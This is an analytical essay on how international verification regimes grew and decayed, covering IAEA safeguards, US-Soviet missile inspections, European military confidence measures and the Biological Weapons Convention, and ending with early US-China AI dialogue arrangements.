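The history of a single monitoring system can sometimes show why monitoring improved, which treaty counts cannot. Governments went from little or no inspection to a good deal of it in three areas: civil nuclear material, American and Soviet missiles, and military activity in Europe. Each improvement might have been caused by an earlier agreement, an outside shock or a change in politics. Governments have since given up much of this inspection, which helps to separate these explanations, because if early agreements act as a ratchet, the gains should last even after relations worsen.

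### Safeguards before 1991

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in 1953, mainly to reduce American and Soviet stocks of bomb material and so reverse the arms race. David Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped draft the agency's founding Statute, recalls in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind, and that none was likely to be achieved soon when the agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957. The Statute allowed inspectors to go "at all times to all places and data" that they needed to check. But a state did not agree to inspections just by joining the agency. Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, explains that each state had to consent separately, usually in an agreement that set out what the safeguards would cover.

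The first agreement, in 1959, covered one small Japanese reactor and its fuel, and several members of the agency's board opposed even that. The Soviet Union called safeguards a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries. India distrusted foreign controls on its young nuclear industry, and some Western European governments wanted to protect their own inspectorate, Euratom. Supporters got the first general rules through the board in 1961 by agreeing to restrict inspectors (Fischer 2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*). Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit, enter the country where the host told them to, follow the routes it chose and accept an escort everywhere.

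In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support safeguards. The board then extended the rules to large reactors in 1964, to plants that extract plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and to fuel factories in 1968. Fischer attributes the Soviet change to the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, the quarrel with China and, above all, fear of West Germany's nuclear programme. None of these causes had much to do with experience of safeguards. The United States also had the agency check many American nuclear exports, so countries that wanted the reactors had to let inspectors in.

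The early agreements did help with the next step. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, whereas earlier agreements had covered particular plants. Fischer writes that the existing system gave the treaty's negotiators something tested to build on. A committee drafted the new model agreement between June 1970 and March 1971, and the drafting would probably have taken longer without a decade of practice.

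The new safeguards covered far more material but gave inspectors only narrow access. West Germany and Japan worried about industrial espionage and resented that their American, British and French competitors would face no inspections. The treaty was worth little without these two countries, so negotiators limited routine visits to agreed "strategic points" inside plants the state had declared. MIT OpenCourseWare's *International Safeguards* notes that the model agreement also capped the number of days inspectors could spend at each type of plant. The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but governments came to see such requests as accusations.

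| Period | What inspectors could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1970 | Check the particular plants and fuel named in an agreement | Look at the rest of a country's nuclear programme |
| 1971–1991 | Check all the nuclear material a state declared | Routinely enter other buildings, even on the same site |
| 1992–1996 | Look for signs of undeclared material, see designs before construction and take environmental samples | Visit undeclared places without a special inspection |
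| Since 1997, where a state accepts the Additional Protocol | Visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice, as well as mines, waste stores and research sites | Search the country at will |

### How Iraq passed inspection

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Twice a year, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimates that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists secretly separated plutonium and tested equipment for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. Some of these buildings stood next to ones the inspectors visited, but the inspectors had no routine right to enter them.

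Iraq violated its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material, but the agreement also let it leave a surprising amount unreported. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) lists the gaps. A state did not have to tell the agency about a new plant until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material, so it could almost finish a secret plant without breaking the rules. The normal reporting rules did not cover early, impure forms of uranium, and Iraq made more than 100 tons of this material at home to feed a hidden processing plant. Foreign suppliers sold Iraq parts for enrichment machines and had no duty to tell the agency. Iraq also did not have to declare the factories where it made such parts, because they contained no nuclear material.

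The agency's habit of checking whether declared material was still in place, while paying little attention to whether a state had declared everything, made these gaps worse. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that officials may have expected intelligence services to warn them of a secret plant. In the year before the 1991 Gulf War, some governments tracked and intercepted Iraq's purchases but did not give the agency this evidence. Even a tip might not have helped, because the agency would have needed a strong case to demand a special inspection.

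Until 1991, safeguards fitted the sceptics' account fairly well. The access rules had hardly changed in twenty years, and a member with a large weapons programme had remained in good standing. Baker points out that all the secret programmes these early safeguards missed either ended or came to light before producing a weapon. In Iraq's case that took a war, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

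### What the agency contributed after the war

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear programme and gave the IAEA much wider rights than any safeguards agreement did. The agency had 35 inspectors and outside experts in Baghdad by mid-May. According to Thorne, who led one of the nuclear missions, the UN's new teams for chemical weapons and missiles took longer to prepare because their members had never worked together. Thorne may be partial, but the dates support this account. The IAEA's head start was modest, since the first chemical weapons team arrived in June.

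The first nuclear mission found most of the declared fuel and no proof of a weapons programme. Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings and scattered rubble to hide what had been there. The inspectors noticed, however, that a supposed transformer factory at Tarmiya had an enormous electricity supply. After they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be magnets for an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s.

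Guards at a military camp then kept the second team out for three days, and by the time it got in, the equipment was gone. When the team arrived unannounced at another camp, guards stopped it again, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Their colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enriching uranium. Experienced inspectors helped, but so did foreign intelligence and a defeated government's fear of further punishment.

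The agency contributed more over the next few years, when it could change its own practice without a new treaty. In February 1992 the board confirmed that inspectors should check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It also asked states to hand over designs as soon as they decided to build a plant. Inspectors began to accept intelligence from governments and to use swabs, from which a laboratory can identify single particles of nuclear material.

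These methods soon exposed a false declaration by North Korea. In 1992 it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one batch. Swabs showed that there had been several batches, and American satellite images revealed two disguised buildings that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council, but inspectors did not get into the buildings. The agency had found the problem under a 1970s-style agreement, which suggests that its failure in Iraq came partly from habit.

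Lawyers still disagree about what the board did in 1992. Rockwood reads the decision as confirming a duty already in the model agreement. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) calls this reading revisionist and argues that officials and states had understood the agency's authority more narrowly for two decades. If Rockwood is right, the weak agreement contained unused powers that a standing body could later use. If her critic is right, the board strengthened monitoring beyond what members had agreed to, which might make a cautious government less willing to sign the next agreement.

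Some changes clearly needed states' consent. After several years of studies and field trials, a committee open to all members of the agency negotiated the Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997. The Protocol requires states to report on their nuclear activities from mining to waste, including research and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Governments worried about costs to industry won some concessions. For example, states do not have to report trade in equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses.

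Rosenthal and colleagues credit the Protocol's success to American leadership, strong technical work by the agency's staff and the willingness of the nuclear-weapon states to accept some of the measures themselves. Alarm about Iraq and North Korea also helped, as did Iraq's inability to obstruct the talks after its defeat and the better political climate after the Cold War. That alarm about Iraq and North Korea seems to best explain the timing, because the access rules had barely changed in the previous twenty years. But without an existing agency, governments would have had to create one, staff it and agree on its basic powers before they could fix anything. They probably could not have done all that in six years.

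The Protocol is voluntary, and not every state has accepted it. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both comprehensive safeguards and the Protocol in force, 47 had safeguards alone and four had neither, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that three more states have since brought the Protocol into force. That leaves about 46 with safeguards alone and two, Equatorial Guinea and South Sudan, with neither. Many of the states without the Protocol have little nuclear activity, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have a good deal.

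An older exemption has also been slow to disappear. From 1974, states with very little nuclear material could sign a short protocol that suspended most of the usual checks. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided this was a weakness and wrote a stricter version, but each state had to agree to switch. At the end of 2024, 15 states still had the old text, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusions about them. The board found the gap and closed it for new states without a crisis, but it could not quickly close it for states already using the exemption.

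### American and Soviet missiles

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could check compliance with SALT I and the ABM Treaty only from a distance. The treaties made this kind of monitoring more secure, because each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other national technical means. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such promises and seven bans on concealment in the Uppsala database, all in bilateral agreements.

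Monitoring improved a little more in the 1970s. During the SALT I talks, Soviet negotiators had discussed their own forces using American figures. By 1979 they had agreed to include an official count of both sides' weapons with SALT II. That treaty also counted every missile of a type tested with several warheads as carrying several, because satellites could not see inside. These steps fit the idea that weak first agreements lead to stronger monitoring, but none of them allowed American inspectors onto Soviet bases.

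Under the 1987 INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Satellites were not enough at Votkinsk because the factory still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. In 1991 START I extended regular inspections to the bases for long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. It also kept resident inspectors at some factories and required each side to share data from its missile tests.

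This sequence is the main evidence for institutional learning. START I's negotiators could reuse definitions and procedures from the INF Treaty. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out INF inspections, and it later took on inspections for START I and for the limits on conventional forces in Europe.

But learning cannot easily explain why the Soviet Union first accepted inspectors. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and in January 1986 he publicly endorsed on-site inspection as part of disarmament. That summer his government let a private group of American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main nuclear test site, although no treaty required it. In September it accepted inspections of military exercises, and in 1987 it accepted them for missiles and, in principle, for chemical weapons.

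These subjects had very different histories. The two countries had never had a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A voluntary arrangement had covered military exercises since 1975, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 did not get its verification protocol until 1990. Yet the Soviet Union granted access on nearly every subject within about two years, which points to the change in Soviet policy as the main cause. If the main cause had been experience with earlier agreements, access should have come first where that experience was longest.

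Supporters of early agreements can reply that some of Gorbachev's advisers had spent years meeting American arms control experts, partly because of SALT. Those meetings may well have made inspection easier for him to accept, but their effect is hard to separate from his economic worries and his wish for better relations with the West. Most plausibly, Gorbachev accepted inspectors for political reasons, and earlier agreements helped the two sides write workable rules for them.

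This history is not good evidence for lock-in either, because the two governments relied on satellites for fifteen years and then adopted inspections once the Soviet Union was willing.

### Military exercises in Europe

A large military exercise can look like preparation for an attack, and can also hide one. The 35 European and North American states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. These confidence-building measures were meant to reduce suspicion, not to prove compliance. They were voluntary, the host decided whether to invite observers, and in the Soviet Union the rule covered only a strip of territory 250 kilometres wide.

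The Final Act also committed its signatories to further meetings. At the second of these, in Madrid, they agreed to negotiate new measures that would be binding, cover Europe as far as the Urals and include adequate verification. The Madrid meeting ended in September 1983, days after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Relations were at one of their lowest points of the Cold War, and Gorbachev was not yet in power. Of the three histories, this one provides the best evidence that a weak agreement can prepare the way for a stronger one in bad political conditions.

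The resulting conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, but the Soviet Union resisted inspections until August 1986, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of its general staff, came to announce that it would accept them. Under the Stockholm Document, states had to announce exercises involving 13,000 troops or 300 tanks at least 42 days ahead, and invite observers to larger ones. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host could not refuse and had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

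The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe followed in 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters from the Atlantic to the Urals. States had to declare where they kept these weapons, and inspectors could visit the sites at short notice and watch the destruction of any surplus.

Europe also provides something close to a test of holding out for strong verification. From 1973, the two alliances held separate talks in Vienna on reducing their troops in central Europe. Western governments wanted reliable figures for Eastern troops and, later, a large number of inspections. The talks ended in 1989 without an agreement. The negotiations that replaced them produced the 1990 treaty, with its strong inspections, in less than two years.

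States that accepted weak terms at Helsinki therefore got some notice of exercises, and their first inspections in 1987. Negotiators who held out for strong terms on troop numbers had no agreement for seventeen years, then got a demanding treaty in 1990. The weak agreement does not seem to have delayed the strong one, and may have helped it, since the negotiators of the 1990 treaty could learn from Stockholm. But both sets of talks led to inspections only after Soviet policy had changed.

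### What governments have since given up

The most striking losses of inspection are in arms control between the United States and Russia. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile and withdrew. Russia denied the charge. The treaty's inspections had already ended in 2001, as planned. Even if they had continued, the inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant would not have seen a missile made elsewhere.

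New START dropped some monitoring when it replaced START I. It had no resident factory inspectors, and each side had to share data from at most five missile tests a year, whereas START I had covered nearly all of them. But it allowed 18 inspections a year and a more direct count of warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number remained clear.

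The two governments paused these visits in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* dates Russia's formal notice that it was suspending the treaty to 28 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia also stopped exchanging data, and the United States then did the same.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia then said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, while American officials said they wanted a better treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range weapons and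 China's growing arsenal. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Washington had declined talks on keeping the old limits (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

Satellites are now the main means of monitoring, as they were in 1972, though they are much better than they were then. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the United States used national technical means to judge that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. But New START's promise not to hide missiles from satellites, which it inherited from earlier treaties, expired with the treaty.

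The European system has decayed as well. Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, after which NATO members suspended theirs. The successor to the Stockholm Document still exists, but when Ukraine used it in February 2022 to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near the border, Russia did not answer, and it invaded later that month.

Nuclear safeguards have held up better, though not in Iran. Iran began to apply the Additional Protocol in 2016 as part of its nuclear deal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran stopped in February 2021, after almost three years of renewed American sanctions. The IAEA (2026) reports that it ended all field inspections there in February 2026 because of the war. By early June it had returned only to the Bushehr power station, and for almost a year it had not been able to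 check 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force, so the agency still had a legal right to inspect that uranium.

### Are the gains hard to reverse?

Stronger inspection does not seem to be permanent in agreements between two rivals. Either side could stop the inspections, and the treaties that provided for them could expire or lose a member. Russia later changed its policy and kept inspectors out, which is unsurprising if they had been admitted mainly because Soviet policy changed.

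The United States and Russia kept inspecting each other's missile bases for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, even though relations were bad and each had other ways of watching the other. If monitoring simply followed the political mood, we would expect the inspections to have ended sooner.

An established international body is harder to undo than a treaty between two countries. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, so losing access to one country does not close the agency down. Some members still oppose its newer powers. Rockwood writes that some responded to a 2013 report on improving safeguards by challenging measures in place since the early 1990s. The agency kept those measures, and a single dissatisfied member cannot abolish them the way Russia ended inspections under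 New START.

Experience may also make lost monitoring easier to restore. When START I expired in December 2009, American and Russian inspections stopped for more than a year, until New START took effect in February 2011. The two governments negotiated the new treaty in about a year, from spring 2009 to its signing in April 2010, while START I had taken nine years. Better relations helped, but so did having the START I text to work from and officials who had carried out the old inspections.

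That advantage fades as people leave and budgets shrink. The Federation of American Scientists warns that cuts at the State Department and other agencies have made the United States less able to carry out a new agreement. It also considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory soon, and suggests an agreement that relies on government and commercial satellites instead.

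Governments have at least begun to discuss the subject again. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Kolinichenko (2026) reported for Russian state television, in *Трамп допустил проведение инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США, Китае и России*, that when Trump was asked whether he would propose inspections in all three countries, he said he thought that would be fine. China has never accepted foreign inspections of its nuclear forces, so the experience gained under START and New START would help only the United States and Russia.

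## Why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system

The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest case to explain for anyone who expects weak agreements to lead to strong ones. The change in Soviet policy opened missile bases and military exercises to inspectors, but it led to only a few visits to biological laboratories. The convention's parties have been trying to strengthen it since 1986, and it still has no inspectors.

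### The bargain of 1972

In the late 1960s, governments in Geneva were discussing chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because a ban on them looked easier to agree. British officials thought verification in the usual sense was impossible, so their draft relied on investigating complaints, including a UN investigation if anyone reported an attack. The Soviet Union insisted on a joint ban until March 1971, then accepted a separate treaty. The final text left out even the investigations Britain had proposed. To reassure governments that wanted chemical weapons banned too, it committed the parties to keep negotiating about them.

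An amendment to the treaty takes effect once a majority of parties accept it, so no single party has a veto, although the amendment binds only those that accept it. But the treaty created no organisation to propose or run better monitoring, and its parties have usually made important decisions by consensus.

### Declarations that many states never made

By 1986 the suspicions over Sverdlovsk and "yellow rain" had damaged confidence in the treaty. At a review conference that year, the parties agreed on confidence-building measures, under which they would exchange information annually on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added questions about defence programmes, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories, but nobody checked any of the answers.

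Between 1987 and 1995, only about 70 of the treaty's nearly 140 parties sent in any declaration, and only 11 did so every year. By the early 2020s, about half the parties took part. Some governments lacked the staff to fill in the forms, which fits Chayes and Chayes's view that states often fail to comply because they lack the means. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still proposed training courses, and letting governments that find the full forms too difficult start with partial declarations. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange while hiding its weapons programme, a problem that more help would not have solved.

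### What the experts found

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts to study verification on purely scientific and technical grounds. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. Some, such as satellite imaging, declarations and surveys of scientific publications, could be carried out from a distance. Others, such as interviews, audits, sampling and permanent monitoring, required access to a site. For each measure, the experts asked how much it would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost and whether it would endanger trade secrets.

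The experts concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that some combinations of measures could strengthen the treaty and increase confidence in it. For example, inspectors might compare a laboratory's declaration with its equipment, its records and interviews with its staff. This conclusion gave supporters of verification enough reason to continue, but the experts did not find that inspectors would catch a determined cheat. The experts' instructions also did not cover whether governments would accept the measures.

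### The protocol and the American objections

A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a separate agreement that would bind only the states that joined it. Talks began the next year. In March 2001 the group's chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have required states to declare their defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other sites. A new organisation would have visited declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

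Countries disagreed about trade as well as inspection. Several developing countries thought export controls on biological equipment discriminated against them, and some wanted to end all restrictions on trade between parties to the convention. They also wanted a committee to promote technology sharing, while exporting countries wanted to keep deciding for themselves what to sell. These disagreements probably slowed the verification talks too.

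On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, and that no redrafting would make it acceptable. American officials gave four main reasons that year:

- The protocol would do little to catch or deter violators, because methods that worked for other weapons did not suit biology.
- Visits and declarations could reveal how the United States defended itself against biological attack.
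- They could also expose companies' trade secrets.
- Other countries could use the protocol to weaken export controls.

Inspections may expose an honest laboratory's secret methods yet fail to find weapons, because a cheat can do the banned work at a site it has not declared.

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American decision halted it. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), by the analyst Richard Guthrie, argues that the group could have continued without that rule, as some delegates wanted. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended that year's review conference for twelve months. From 2003 they met annually to discuss subjects such as national laws and laboratory security, but not to negotiate verification. The treaty had no permanent support unit until 2006, when the parties created one with only three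 staff.

### The attempt that began in 2022

At the 2022 review conference, the parties created a working group to strengthen the treaty, and put verification back on its agenda. The group had 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) notes that the original schedule gave only ten of the 60 days to compliance and verification. The group has to agree on its report by consensus.

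The Working Group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025, but delegates had agreed only about half of its draft when that year's last session closed. Progress was faster in 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 90.6 per cent of the text by the second morning of the August session. By the end of the session, the figure was 93.5 per cent, including passages they had approved only informally.

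The group was further from success than these percentages suggest. All agreement was provisional, so a government could withdraw its consent if the whole report failed. Delegates had also left the hardest subjects until last. In the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, the chair compared the remaining work to the last steps of a climb in the Himalayas.

In August, delegates settled most of the verification section, which covers what a future group would discuss. They reached a compromise by following the treaty's own list of what it bans. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning meeting, the group would discuss banned activities, germs and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. A few points on verification remained open, as did the role of the annual meetings, the funding of technical help and restrictions on trade. Governments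 also disagreed about whether the new bodies should have to decide by consensus. A consensus rule would let a state that opposes verification block it again at the next stage.

The October 2025 draft shows how limited the package is, although delegates have revised the wording since.

| Subject | What the draft would create | What it would not create |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Another working group, open to all parties | Inspectors or compulsory declarations |
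| Information exchange | Training, help with the forms and regular reviews of the questions | A way to check whether the answers are true |
| Science | A permanent system for reviewing new developments and advising the parties | A body that judges whether states are complying |
| Staff | Seven permanent posts in the support unit, up from four | A dedicated organisation |

The next group would examine on-site and off-site checks, compulsory declarations, investigations and options for an organisation. The draft also encourages states to run trial inspections with industry. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) found a clear consensus in favour of creating this group. But under the October draft, the group would normally report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, sixty years after the first states signed the treaty. Even if the group succeeded, governments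 would probably still have to negotiate and ratify a binding agreement.

The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the opening meeting that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the process could collapse without an agreement. Even if the group agreed on a report, the review conference in 2027 would still have to approve it.

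### Why chemical weapons were different

In 1971 governments separated the negotiations on biological and chemical weapons, which created something close to a test of signing early. They accepted a weak ban on biological weapons and kept negotiating about chemical ones. By 1993 they had a Chemical Weapons Convention with compulsory declarations, routine inspections and a permanent organisation in The Hague, while the biological treaty had only its information exchange.

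The negotiators on chemical weapons wrote a new treaty that banned making and owning the weapons as well as using them, rather than adding inspectors to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned only their use. Writing a new treaty was probably easier than changing the old one, but it cannot be the main reason that chemical weapons got inspectors and biological weapons did not, because the proposed biological protocol would also have been a separate agreement with its own organisation.

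The consensus rule alone doesn't explain the difference between the biological and chemical treaties either. The Conference on Disarmament, where governments negotiated the chemical treaty, also works by consensus. It finished the treaty because no important member was willing to block the final text. The Soviet Union had accepted mandatory inspections in 1987, and Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s had made the danger obvious. In 1991 the United States gave up its demand to keep a small chemical weapons stockpile until other countries had joined.

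American chemical companies were also more willing to accept inspections than American drug companies were. Chemical companies helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and tested them at their own plants. They also had a commercial reason to want the United States to join, since the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. Their trade association estimated that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. Drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol because a sample from a drug factory may contain a living organism that took years to develop, and a competitor could grow more of it.

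Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of them, so inspectors can count a stockpile and watch it being destroyed. A laboratory can keep a tiny sample of a dangerous germ and grow a large quantity later. Both treaties allow peaceful uses of the substances they cover, but the chemical treaty's inspectors have lists of chemicals and quantities that help them decide where to look.

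The comparison with chemical weapons gives some support to holding out for verification, but the two cases were not equally difficult. Britain proposed negotiating the bans separately partly because it thought a biological ban could come first. If governments had refused to sign in 1972, they might have ended up with neither a biological ban nor inspectors. Holding out on chemical weapons also meant that no global treaty banned making or stockpiling them for another two decades.

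### Treaty design, biology or national interests

The treaty has no agency whose staff could develop inspection methods or argue for them, which probably made every later attempt at verification harder. The habit of consensus has also made it easy to block even routine business. Since 2022, for example, Russia's objections over how observers take part have reduced the annual meetings to formalities. Sceptics could cite these obstacles as evidence that the treaty locked in its own weakness, but its review conferences also launched the expert study, the information exchange and the present working group. Lock-in explains the slow progress better than it explains why the nearly finished protocol failed in 2001.

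Verification is technically difficult because a vaccine maker and a weapons maker may grow the same germ in the same kind of tank. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, warn that lists of dangerous germs can create a false sense of security, because scientists can now turn seemingly harmless organisms into deadly ones. Watching only the highest-security laboratories would also miss work spread across many small ones. They suggest using evidence from many sources to rate each country's compliance on a scale, rather than as a simple yes or no.

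Even a fairly accurate inspection system could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that ten of 1,000 laboratories are hiding weapons work, and that inspectors flag 80 per cent of those ten and 5 per cent of the rest. They would flag eight guilty laboratories and about fifty innocent ones, so only about one in seven flagged laboratories would be guilty. Further visits could clear many of the innocent ones, but each visit would put more secrets at risk.

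Inspections can still help expose a biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not explain this, and in July 1995 it admitted making biological agents for weapons. It admitted putting them into weapons only after a senior official defected the next month. Littlewood and Lentzos say that accounting for materials will not work as a way to judge compliance with the treaty. Large discrepancies can be useful clues, as they were in Iraq, although the inspectors there had exceptional powers over a defeated country and needed four years. A large programme like the Soviet one would also have been easier to find than a few scientists in a small laboratory.

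National interests best explain why the protocol failed when it did. Britain, Germany and many other governments with their own drug industries were willing to continue, so neither biology nor trade secrets made American rejection inevitable. The United States also had a large biological defence programme to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government said this was defensive research, but critics thought it should have appeared in the annual declarations. The episode shows why the United States might have feared inspections and how hard inspectors would have found it to judge what they saw.

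American policy has changed several times since. In November 2024 the United States and six other countries put forward ideas for an implementation organisation whose staff could make familiarisation visits to the highest-security laboratories. In 2025, under a new president, the United States promoted its own plan to use AI for verification, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter summary from the research institute SIPRI. By August 2026 American delegates were questioning references to "legally binding" measures. Biology did not change enough in those two years to explain these shifts in policy.

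The United States is one of several obstacles. China, Iran and Russia say they want a binding treaty, but in 2026 Guthrie singled out Russia and Iran for raising objections in recent sessions. Russia wants agreed lists of germs and limits on quantities. Most Western governments think this approach does not fit the treaty, because whether a germ is allowed depends on its intended use. Iran mainly wants access to technology and relief from sanctions. A government that expects another to block strict verification can also support it without risking inspections, so public support for a binding treaty is weak evidence that a state would accept inspectors.

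The most plausible explanation combines these causes. Biology is hard to inspect, so the benefits of verification are uncertain, while the risks to secrets are easy to see. A powerful government can therefore decide that it would lose more than it gained from verification, and the consensus rule lets it stop everyone else from adopting it.

### Did the treaty stop biological weapons from spreading?

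Defenders of the treaty point out that biological weapons have not become common, though many people feared they would. Guthrie gives the treaty a "major part" in this, and Guterres told the December meeting that it had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years. The treaty now has about 190 parties, and no government openly claims a right to own biological weapons.

The spread of these weapons is hard to measure, however. When the treaty was signed, American officials suspected about four countries of having programmes, and by 1989 they suspected at least ten. Later evidence confirmed far fewer, mainly those of the Soviet Union and Iraq and a small one in South Africa. The United States has more recently accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes. Without inspectors, outsiders cannot tell how many programmes they have missed.

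The treaty is also only one possible reason countries have held back from biological weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons before the treaty existed. Germs act slowly, can infect the attacker's own side and are difficult to turn into reliable weapons. Countries with nuclear weapons may see little need for biological ones.

Chemical weapons, which countries could legally make and stockpile before the 1993 treaty, provide a rough comparison. The United States resumed production in 1987, and Iraq used them on a large scale against Iran and its own Kurdish population. No country openly built or used biological weapons during the same period. The Biological Weapons Convention's ban on possession may have helped, because a government could not display such weapons or openly recruit people to build them. But chemical weapons act faster and are more useful on a battlefield, so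 some of the difference would probably have existed without the ban. The convention deserves some credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming a normal part of national arsenals, but much less for preventing secret programmes.

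## First AI agreements and the plans to strengthen them

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but its legal text defines what it bans. The understandings between the United States and China on AI are political statements, and neither government has announced a right to check the other's conduct under any of them. Several research groups have proposed ways to move from such statements to real monitoring, but their plans rely on tools that only partly exist.

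### The incident channel and the dialogue

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommended building on this with official talks about military uses of AI. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing and discussed a broader government dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* ranks the dialogue among the summit's most important results, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides did not formalise it at the time.

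On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the resulting White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. (The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence".) *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both steps but kept the term AI.

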